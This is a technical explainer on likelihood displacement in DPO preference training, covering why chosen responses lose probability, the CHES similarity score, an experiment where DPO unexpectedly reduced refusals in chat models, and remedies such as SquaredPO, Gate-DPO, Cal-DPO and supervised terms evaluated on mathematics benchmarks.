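Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". The harmful cases in the table, like this one, are those where the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings. The largest fall in probability was harmless because Llama-3-8B almost stopped producing "Yes" but produced other spellings of the same answer instead, such as " Yes", which is a different token because of the space before it.

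Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps. After 100 steps it was still 0.18 higher than at the start. The chosen token gained probability over the whole of training, so this case does not meet the paper's definition of displacement.

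The harmful shift in OLMo-1B was also temporary. In the runs with "No" and "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, and it was among the three fastest-growing tokens in all eight runs the researchers kept. By step 25, " no" had gained 0.90. By step 100, " no" and " No" had gained 0.40 and 0.44, so the model was answering no again. A developer who stopped at step 5 would have had a model that often gave the opposite of the chosen answer.

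None of this required supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to almost zero after the model was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", although the tokens that gained probability had similar meanings. In Gemma-2B, "Yes" again gained probability when the model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". When the researchers replaced DPO with IPO, the variant that aims for a fixed margin, "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B, but "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell only from 0.99 to 0.95.

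### Why the chosen token can fall

A language model gives every token a score. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for all tokens, so for one-token answers the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two scores.

Suppose training could adjust each token's score independently. A DPO step would then raise the chosen token's score, lower the rejected token's score by the same amount and leave all the others alone. For a small step, the chosen token's log-probability would change in proportion to:

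$$1-\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

The rate of change of the chosen token's log-probability is never negative, so that token would always gain. If "No" starts at 0.8 and "Never" and "Yes" at 0.1 each, the log-probabilities change at rates of +0.3 for "No", −1.7 for "Never" and −0.7 for "Yes".

Real models can't adjust scores independently. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden vector, and each token has a vector of its own. A token's score is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. All the scores depend on the same hidden vector, so moving it to separate two tokens moves every other score as well. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. With W for a token's vector, the score of any token z changes in proportion to:

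$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big)$$

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how the chosen token can lose probability. Each score also includes a constant that training doesn't change, so that the starting probabilities can take any values.

| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Change in score per unit step | Initial change in log-probability per unit step | Probability after one full unit |
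|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 3) | 0.80 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.28 |
| Never | (−2, 3) | 0.10 | −2 | −1.2 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (2, 3) | 0.10 | +2 | +2.8 | 0.71 |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 0), so each token's score changes by the first number in its vector. The average change, weighted by the starting probabilities, is −0.8. Subtracting this average from a token's score change gives the change in its log-probability.

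We can read the first number as how affirmative a token is, and the second as something all three answers share. "No" and "Never" differ only in the first number, where "No" is slightly less negative. The update therefore makes the model more affirmative, and "Yes" gains the most. With a beta of 1, the margin grows from 0 to 1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, even though "No" loses almost two thirds of its probability.

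This example moves only the hidden vector. Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which has the same effect as adjusting their scores independently and pushes the chosen token up. Razin and colleagues combine the two effects. With h for the hidden vector, the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to:

$$\Big(W_{y_w}-\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,W_z\Big)\cdot\big(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big)\;+\;\big(1-\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

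In the example this comes to −0.2 + 0.3‖h‖², so the probability of "No" falls only if the hidden vector is shorter than about 0.8. Shared features can therefore cause displacement, but don't always.

The formula describes a single instant and assumes that training can move hidden vectors freely. In a real network, these vectors depend on many layers of parameters, so the balance between the two effects may be different. The researchers checked one part of the explanation and found that, in the models they tested, most of the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors was perpendicular to the chosen token's vector. Moving a hidden vector in that direction can therefore favour tokens whose meaning is unrelated or opposite to the chosen token's.

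### Measuring similarity in longer responses

In a longer response, the model computes a new hidden vector before each token. Razin and colleagues show that the chosen response's log-probability then also depends on the inner products between the two responses' hidden vectors. They use this to define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H(y) is the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes for response y, the score is:

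$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\|H(y_w)\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. For example, suppose the chosen response's vectors sum to (3, 1). If the rejected response's vectors sum to (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If they sum to (1, −2), the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

The score simplifies the exact formula, in which each inner product has a coefficient that can be positive or negative. The researchers replaced every coefficient with 1. This is a rough approximation, because on average slightly more than 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined.

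To test it, they calculated the score for pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They selected groups of 512 pairs around the lowest, 25th percentile, median, 75th percentile and highest scores, and ran DPO separately on each group. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of the results in every model. Chosen responses lost the most log-probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained in those with the lowest. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the responses' final hidden vectors.

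Part of this success may come from response length. Almost all inner products between hidden vectors are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses, and those with low scores had longer chosen ones. Comparing CHES with the difference in length alone would show how much the hidden vectors contribute beyond length.

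Other pairs in the dataset can also make displacement worse. This can happen when a token is the chosen answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another, but the researchers prove that it can also happen without such a conflict. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never" on one prompt and "Yes" over "Maybe" on another. If the model already assigns "Yes" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt, and the two prompts have similar hidden vectors, training on the second prompt lowers the probability of "No" on the first.

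### Does the rejected response dominate training?

Some researchers explain the weak or falling probability of chosen responses by an imbalance in the loss. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, express the loss in terms of two ratios. One is the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and the other is the same ratio for the rejected response. They show that:

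$$\frac{\text{sensitivity of the loss to the chosen ratio}}{\text{sensitivity of the loss to the rejected ratio}}=\frac{\text{rejected ratio}}{\text{chosen ratio}}$$

If training has doubled the chosen response's probability and halved the rejected one's, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected response's ratio as to the chosen one's. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones.

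The calculation is correct, but training changes a model's parameters, not these ratios directly. The same small change in log-probability moves a ratio of 2 four times as far as a ratio of 0.5. This cancels the difference in sensitivity, which is why the gradient derived earlier pushes the two log-probabilities equally. The argument also can't explain displacement, because by this argument the chosen response's probability should rise slowly, whereas in displacement it falls. Feng and colleagues did no experiments, but they add informally that the two pushes may partly cancel when the responses are nearly the same, which is closer to the explanation based on shared features.

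*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) bases its account on the fact, shown earlier, that giving the rejected response zero probability is enough to minimise the loss for a pair. Like the comparison of policies A and B, this explains why the loss permits displacement, but not why training moves towards it.

The proposed remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. This average can't reach zero, so lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss only so far. If the policy's weight in the average is 0.5, the chosen response must keep at least half of its original probability. The proof of this bound assumes a single preference pair and a loss that falls at every step.

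Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland give a different account, based on what they call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response mostly raises the probability of the most likely response, and it can lower the probabilities of the others. The table gives an example with four possible one-token responses whose scores are independent. It shows how fast their log-probabilities change if training only pushes the rejected response down, and if it also pushes the chosen one up, as DPO does.

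| Response | Starting probability | Only pushing the rejected response down | Also pushing the chosen response up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.60 | +0.225 | −0.15 |
| Chosen | 0.20 | −0.175 | +0.85 |
| Another | 0.15 | −0.225 | −0.15 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | −1.325 | −1.15 |

Pushing down the rejected response lowers the probability of the chosen one, but pushing up the chosen response raises that probability by more. Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens for one-token responses when the hidden vector is fixed, so the squeezing effect alone can't explain their one-token results.

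The proof doesn't cover longer responses. After the first token where the two responses differ, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text. At those positions in the rejected response, DPO only lowers the probabilities of the rejected tokens, so squeezing could still occur there and affect other predictions through shared parameters.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports results that fit this idea, from training Pythia-410M, a small model, on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. Squeezing would shift probability to the most likely output in this way, but the measurements don't rule out a contribution from shared features.

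### Training models to refuse unsafe requests

The one-token experiments are artificial, so Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, refuse unsafe requests more often. They used 435 of the 450 unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a separate model classified each response as a refusal or not. When only one response was a refusal, the researchers labelled it as the better one. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose between the two.

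Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After one epoch of DPO, the models refused much less often.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates for the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses fell too. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain these drops, because nothing in the training rewarded helpful answers to unsafe requests. The reward model's rankings of similar responses didn't cause them either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

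The likely explanation is the same as in the "No" and "Never" example. Two refusals have much in common, so the update depends on their few differences and can move the model away from refusing altogether. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers generally had higher length-corrected CHES scores than mixed pairs. When the researchers trained on only one of these two kinds of pair, refusal rates fell about as much as they did with the full dataset.

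The high learning rate, which controls the size of each update, may have made the effect larger. The researchers tried five rates and chose the largest that still lowered the loss over the epoch, which was 50 times the rate in the one-token experiments. They don't claim that DPO usually has this effect, and they point out that developers have used it successfully to improve how models follow instructions.

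### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

Razin and colleagues then compared two ways to prevent the fall in refusals. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs and added a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen response. They tried three strengths for this term and used the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

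Both methods prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. With more than 15%, refusal rates fell again.

Filtering changed the amount of training as well as the kind of pairs. The training set had about 370 prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. If the filtered run also lasted one epoch, it made a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full dataset. Training on a random selection of the same size would show how much of the benefit came from choosing distinct pairs. Less training can't be the whole explanation, though, because refusal rates rose above their starting level.

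In another run, the researchers replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from a variety of models, always pairing a refusal with a compliant answer. DPO then raised the log-probabilities of the chosen responses and didn't reduce refusals. The learning rate was one fifth as large, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that pairing clearly different responses may be a simpler solution than calculating CHES scores.

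### Replacing the KL penalty

More recent work changes the loss instead of the data. In February 2026, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, looked for a penalty that gives the policy less reason to abandon the responses in the dataset. The KL divergence belongs to a larger family of measures called f-divergences:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

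For the KL divergence, f(t) is t log t. Other choices of f give losses like DPO's, with the derivative of f replacing the logarithm in the implicit reward.

DPO's loss would provably be the same if the penalty in the RLHF objective applied only to responses in the dataset. Moving probability to a response outside the dataset would then incur no penalty.

Suppose that one of these outside responses has at least as high a reward as any in the dataset. The function t log t is lowest when t is 1/e, about 0.37. Giving a dataset response more than 37% of its original probability would therefore increase the penalty without increasing the reward. The best policy under this objective cuts the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response to 37% or less of their original values. To remove this incentive, f must have its lowest point at a ratio of 1 or more.

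Pipano and colleagues selected f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at exactly 1, and called the resulting method SquaredPO. If ρ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, the implicit reward becomes:

$$\beta\,\frac{\log \rho}{\rho}$$

This is DPO's implicit reward with beta divided by ρ. When a response loses probability, its effective beta grows, which the researchers describe as stronger regularisation.

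They prove that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. If beta is 1 in the earlier example, policy A has a SquaredPO margin of 1.7 and policy B has one of 51.9. SquaredPO therefore gives policy B a lower loss, even though policy B cut the chosen response to a fifth of its original probability.

SquaredPO may reduce displacement because it needs much smaller changes in log-probability to satisfy its loss. At the beta of 0.01 used in the experiments, DPO reaches a margin of 4 only when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities has widened by 400. SquaredPO reaches the same margin if the rejected response's log-probability falls by about 4.5 and the chosen response's stays the same. Testing DPO with a larger beta would help show whether SquaredPO's penalty is better or just keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

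The main experiments used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the starting model's.

| Epochs of training | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

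DPO made the model progressively worse after the first epoch, while SquaredPO kept it about level with the starting model. This is evidence that SquaredPO tolerates long training, but not that it produces better summaries. After one epoch, the two methods also had nearly identical scores on two chat benchmarks. The researchers had not tuned SquaredPO's settings, so it might do better than these results suggest.

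Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO.

### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Mouiche and Bahi proposed another change in May 2026. Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on a rejected response once the policy already finds it unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. With s for the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the main version of the gate is:

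$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

The gate is almost 1 when s is 0.5, exactly 0.5 when s is 0.10, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. Training treats the gate as a constant when calculating the gradient, so it doesn't push the policy to change the gate.

The gate also changes how strongly training pushes up the chosen response. Suppose beta is 0.1, the chosen response has kept its original probability, and the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 20. Under DPO, the margin is 2, and the weight on the update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. With a gate of 0.08, the margin is only 0.15 and the weight is 0.46. The push on the chosen response is almost four times as strong as under DPO, while the push on the rejected response is less than a third as strong.

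Mouiche and Bahi tested the method on four models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback. The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on the dialogue data. It includes DPO-Shift, which weakens the push on rejected responses regardless of how likely each one is, and Cal-DPO, which ties implicit rewards to fixed values with an anchoring term.

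| Method | Chosen minus rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO and DPO-Shift separated the chosen and rejected responses the most, but made both much less likely. Gate-DPO raised the probability of chosen responses and largely preserved that of unrelated ones. Cal-DPO had nearly the same effect on chosen responses without a gate, so gating is one of several ways to prevent displacement. The gate weakens one push and strengthens the other, so the results can't establish which change helped.

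Displacement varied widely in severity. With ordinary DPO, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B on the dialogue data, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. In LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13. Gate-DPO raised it in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

There is much less evidence that the responses improved. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared outputs from two of the models on 30 prompts. In 32 comparisons covering DPO and three of its variants, the gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. With 30 prompts, chance can move a single win rate by about 18 percentage points either way. All 32 results favour gating, but they are far from independent because they come from the same prompts and two models. Mouiche and Bahi leave human evaluation, standard chat benchmarks and safety tests to future work.

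## Mathematical reasoning, where only some answers are correct

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check solutions automatically and pair a correct solution with a wrong one. The label then establishes both that the chosen solution is better than the rejected one and that no other response to the prompt is more correct. The DPO loss does not use this second fact, because it depends only on the margin.

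### What a correctness label adds

In the comparison of policies A and B, policy B was right only if the model's other responses were much better than the chosen one. A correct solution rules this out. Suppose that every correct solution has a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0, and let p be the probability that the reference policy solves the problem. The best policy under the RLHF objective then multiplies the probability of each correct solution by:

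$$\frac{1}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

The denominator is never more than 1, so no correct solution should lose probability. With a beta of 1, the factor is 2.02 for a problem the reference policy solves 20% of the time, 1.46 for one it solves half the time, and 1.07 for one it solves 90% of the time. This calculation treats all correct solutions as equally good and assumes the policy can adjust each one's probability freely, which a real model can't do.

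If a response is just a final answer and only one answer is correct, the model's accuracy is the probability it assigns to that answer. Policy A would be right 40% of the time and policy B only 4%, although both have a DPO loss of 0.223. If the prompt asked for a poem instead, the 95% probability that policy B assigns to other responses might include many good poems.

Written solutions fall between these two cases. A problem has one correct answer but many correct ways to reach it, so one correct solution can lose probability to another. However, changing one digit can make a solution wrong, while changing one word in a chat response usually does no harm. Lowering a correct solution's probability without controlling which responses gain it is therefore more likely to do damage in mathematics than in chat.

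### DPO, KTO and NCA on the same model

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, tested this with a family of models called Eurus. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on correct solutions to mathematics, programming and logic problems, and on general instruction data. They then trained this model with three methods, using 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at such problems and 340,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback.

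The three methods were DPO; Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable; and noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which trains on responses with explicit rewards. The table gives percentages for some of the 12 tests.

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (programming) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 55.5 | 50.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
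| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| GSM-Plus (mathematics) | 52.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| Mathematics over several turns | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

DPO lowered the score on eight of the 12 tests. DPO, KTO and NCA all widened the margin between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses, and all three lowered the rewards of rejected responses. DPO also lowered the rewards of chosen responses to below zero, which means that those responses became less probable than under the reference policy. KTO and NCA raised the rewards of chosen responses, which stayed positive.

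Yuan and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the scores. They argue that ignoring the reward level does little harm in conversation, where a prompt has many valid answers, but matters in reasoning, where correct answers are far fewer than incorrect ones. At the last training step, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses were highest under KTO, followed by NCA and then DPO. The average scores were in the same order.

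This correlation covers only three methods, which also differ in other ways. Three methods can be ranked in six orders, so a match could easily be chance. The LeetCode score fell under all three, including the two that raised the chosen rewards. In a 70-billion-parameter model, NCA averaged slightly higher than KTO (59.0 versus 58.4), while DPO training failed because the rewards fell without limit.

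The same researchers report a more direct test, but on a separate reward model, not a policy. To the Bradley–Terry loss they added two terms that apply to each response alone:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

These terms, which apply only to the reasoning pairs, push the chosen response's reward above zero and the rejected one's below it. Both the extra terms and the ranking loss helped this reward model judge reasoning. On the reasoning comparisons in the benchmark RewardBench, the model picked the better response 87.0% of the time with both, 77.5% with the ranking loss alone, and 84.2% with the extra terms alone. On difficult chat comparisons, it scored 65.3% with both and about 59% with either one alone.

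### Adding a supervised loss

One way to keep the chosen response's probability up is to add the loss from supervised fine-tuning. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this combination, where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The coefficient alpha (α) sets the strength of the supervised term. The experiments used an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.1. With these values, the supervised term pushes up the log-probability of a 200-token chosen solution with a constant strength of 1/200, or 0.005. DPO's push is ten times as strong at the start but weakens as the margin grows. The two are equal at a margin of about 2.9, and at a margin of 4 the supervised push is almost three times as strong. The supervised term therefore matters most on pairs that already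 have a large margin.

The researchers trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems with about 7,500 in its training set. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. These are the test accuracies after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
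| Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1% |

Combining the two losses worked much better than using either alone. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO didn't have the same effect, so the supervised loss has to be present during preference training. Supervised fine-tuning alone also raised the log-probabilities of wrong solutions almost to the level of correct ones, which may be why it needed the comparison with rejected solutions.

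During training, the log-probabilities of the correct solutions in the dataset fell with plain DPO and rose with the supervised term. Plain DPO still raised accuracy by about six points, so the model must have become more likely to produce a correct solution even as the particular ones in the dataset became less likely. A fall in the chosen responses' probability is therefore not a reliable sign of a fall in accuracy, though here the gain was much smaller than with the supervised term.

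Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure, each time with new solutions from the latest model, and accuracy reached 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in the second, third and fourth rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so most of the second round's improvement came from using the updated model. The supervised term isn't always necessary in mathematics, since a similar term didn't help Lanchantin and colleagues when they trained on fresh pairs.

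### KTO's separate scores

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares each response with a reference point instead of with another response. The method is based on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the outcome is a response's implicit reward, and the reference point is beta times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which equals the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses.

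*MR-Align* (2025) gives the loss for each response as λ − v, where v is the response's value and λ is a weight that can differ between desirable and undesirable responses. With z₀ for the reference point, the value is:

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z_0\big) & \text{if the response is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_0-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

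The loss on a desirable response is low only if that response's own implicit reward is above the reference point, so making an undesirable response less probable doesn't make up for a desirable one becoming less probable.

KTO pushes hardest on responses near the reference point, and the push weakens in both directions. With beta and both weights equal to 1, the chosen response has a loss of 0.36 under policy A and 0.88 under policy B, so the loss correctly ranks B as worse for that response. But if the reference point is held fixed, the upward push is only about half as strong under B as under A. KTO therefore pushes less on responses that have already fallen a long way.

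Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. Splitting the pairs discards the information about which responses belong together and adds the assumption that every chosen response is good in itself. That assumption is justified when the pairs come from an answer checker. The researchers conclude that the best loss depends on the setting.

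### Cal-DPO's fixed targets

Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) pulls both responses towards specific values. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, write the loss in terms of the logarithm of each response's probability ratio, which is the implicit reward before multiplying by beta. With u_w for the chosen response and u_l for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)+\Big(u_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(u_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

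The first term is the DPO loss without beta. The squared terms are zero when the chosen response's log-ratio is 1/(2β) and the rejected response's is −1/(2β). With a beta of 1, these targets are 0.5 and −0.5, so the chosen response should reach 1.65 times its probability under the reference policy, and the rejected response 0.61 times.

Policy A has log-ratios of ln 2 and −ln 2, or 0.693 and −0.693. Each is 0.193 from its target, so the squared terms add 0.075 to the ranking loss of 0.223. Policy B has log-ratios of ln 0.2 and ln 0.05, or −1.609 and −2.996. Their squared distances from the targets are 4.45 and 6.23, and the total loss is 10.90. The table compares the losses discussed so far, with alpha, beta and KTO's weights all equal to 1 and each response treated as a single token.

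| Loss | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 1.14 | 3.44 |
| KTO, summed over both responses | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.30 | 10.90 |

All three anchored losses are lower for policy A, and would be even if the model's other responses were better than the chosen one. This results from the design of the losses, not from evidence in the pair. Favoring A is right when the chosen response is a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

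Cal-DPO's exact targets are harder to justify. Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated when the log-ratio equals the true reward divided by beta. But under the best policy, the log-ratio equals the reward divided by beta minus the logarithm of the partition function Z(x), so the best policy is calibrated only if Z(x) is 1. The rewards that made policy A the best policy were 1.386 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. With those rewards, calibration would give the chosen response a probability of 0.80 and the rejected one 0.20, leaving no probability for any other response.

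When nobody has measured the rewards, the researchers use targets of 1/2 for every chosen response and −1/2 for every rejected one. These targets set the reward level by convention. They also set the margin at 1, in DPO's units, whether the preference is close or clear. Some methods in the next section set margins from ratings instead.

A single target also doesn't fit problems of different difficulty. With the common beta of 0.1, the target for a chosen response is 5, which means the response must become 148 times as probable. If a model already solves a problem half the time, the total probability of its correct solutions can at most double, so they can't all reach this target. A particular long solution can reach it because its initial probability is tiny, but then the model may be learning that solution's wording more than its method.

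At this beta, the squared terms also dominate the start of training, pushing each log-probability with a strength of 10, compared with 0.5 from the ranking term. Cal-DPO is then closer to fitting two fixed targets than to DPO with a small correction. Beta also has a new role, because it sets those targets directly.

Despite these problems, Cal-DPO did well in the researchers' tests. They trained the supervised version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The comparison below includes IPO, which aims for a fixed margin; SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough; and CPO, which adds a supervised loss on the chosen response.

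| Method | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 1.25 | 11.52 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 1.38 | 12.45 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 2.15 | 13.32 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 |

DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about six points, and Cal-DPO raised it by almost seven. During training, the implicit rewards of chosen responses fell below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO. CPO, which has a supervised term, came close to Cal-DPO on GSM8K, so keeping the chosen response likely may matter more than Cal-DPO's particular targets. SLiC came even closer, although the formula the researchers give for it contains only a ranking loss. A loss that stops pushing the two responses apart at a certain margin may therefore prevent much of the harm, even without a term that keeps the chosen response likely. The MATH scores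 are all too low to show much about the methods.

The researchers also tested models on summarisation and dialogue, where many responses can be good. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's output with the dataset's chosen responses. This comparison included DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024) to fix failures of preference optimisation.

| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
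|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4% | 64.6% |

Here the supervised term made DPO worse on both tasks, although it had helped a lot in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. This fits the idea that raising the probability of one particular response is more useful when few others are correct, but the two experiments also used different models and data. Cal-DPO improved on DPO in both settings, so its advantage can't come only from the special role of correctness in mathematics.

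### Pairs that differ in a few steps

More recent evidence comes from pairs of nearly identical solutions. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to correct only the faulty steps while keeping the original style. They discarded corrections that changed more than 60% of the text, which left about 4,000 pairs.

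DPO's two pushes cancel on what both responses have in common, so training on these pairs neither rewards nor discourages the correct steps at the start of both solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected solution does reinforce those steps, but this also makes the wrong solution more probable, because it starts with them too. Lin and Han observed this side effect in training.

They replaced the ranking loss with one that classifies each response separately as correct or wrong:

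$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This has the same form as the extra terms in the Eurus reward model, but it uses the policy's implicit rewards. With a beta of 1, the loss is 0.81 for policy A and 1.84 for policy B. At the start of training, the upward push from the correct solution and the downward push from the wrong one cancel on the shared steps. If the wrong solution's log-probability then falls more than the correct one's rises, the upward push becomes stronger and the loss begins to reinforce the shared steps.

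A second version, BCO, subtracts a running average of all implicit rewards from each response's implicit reward before classifying the response. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics tests, along with results on two tests of other abilities, finding winning moves in Connect Four and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Training | Mathematics | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
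| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Supervised, on corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| BCE | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| BCO | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO barely changed mathematics scores, while both classification losses raised them by about five points. Under DPO, the implicit rewards of correct solutions stopped growing, and those of wrong solutions fell sharply. Lin and Han conclude that relative ranking isn't enough for reasoning.

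The result for BCO complicates this conclusion, because BCO did slightly better in mathematics than BCE, although only BCE fixes the level of the implicit rewards. BCO subtracts their average, so its loss changes when one pair's rewards fall relative to the others, but not when all rewards fall by the same amount. If the average came from a single pair, BCO would have the same loss of 0.81 for policies A and B.

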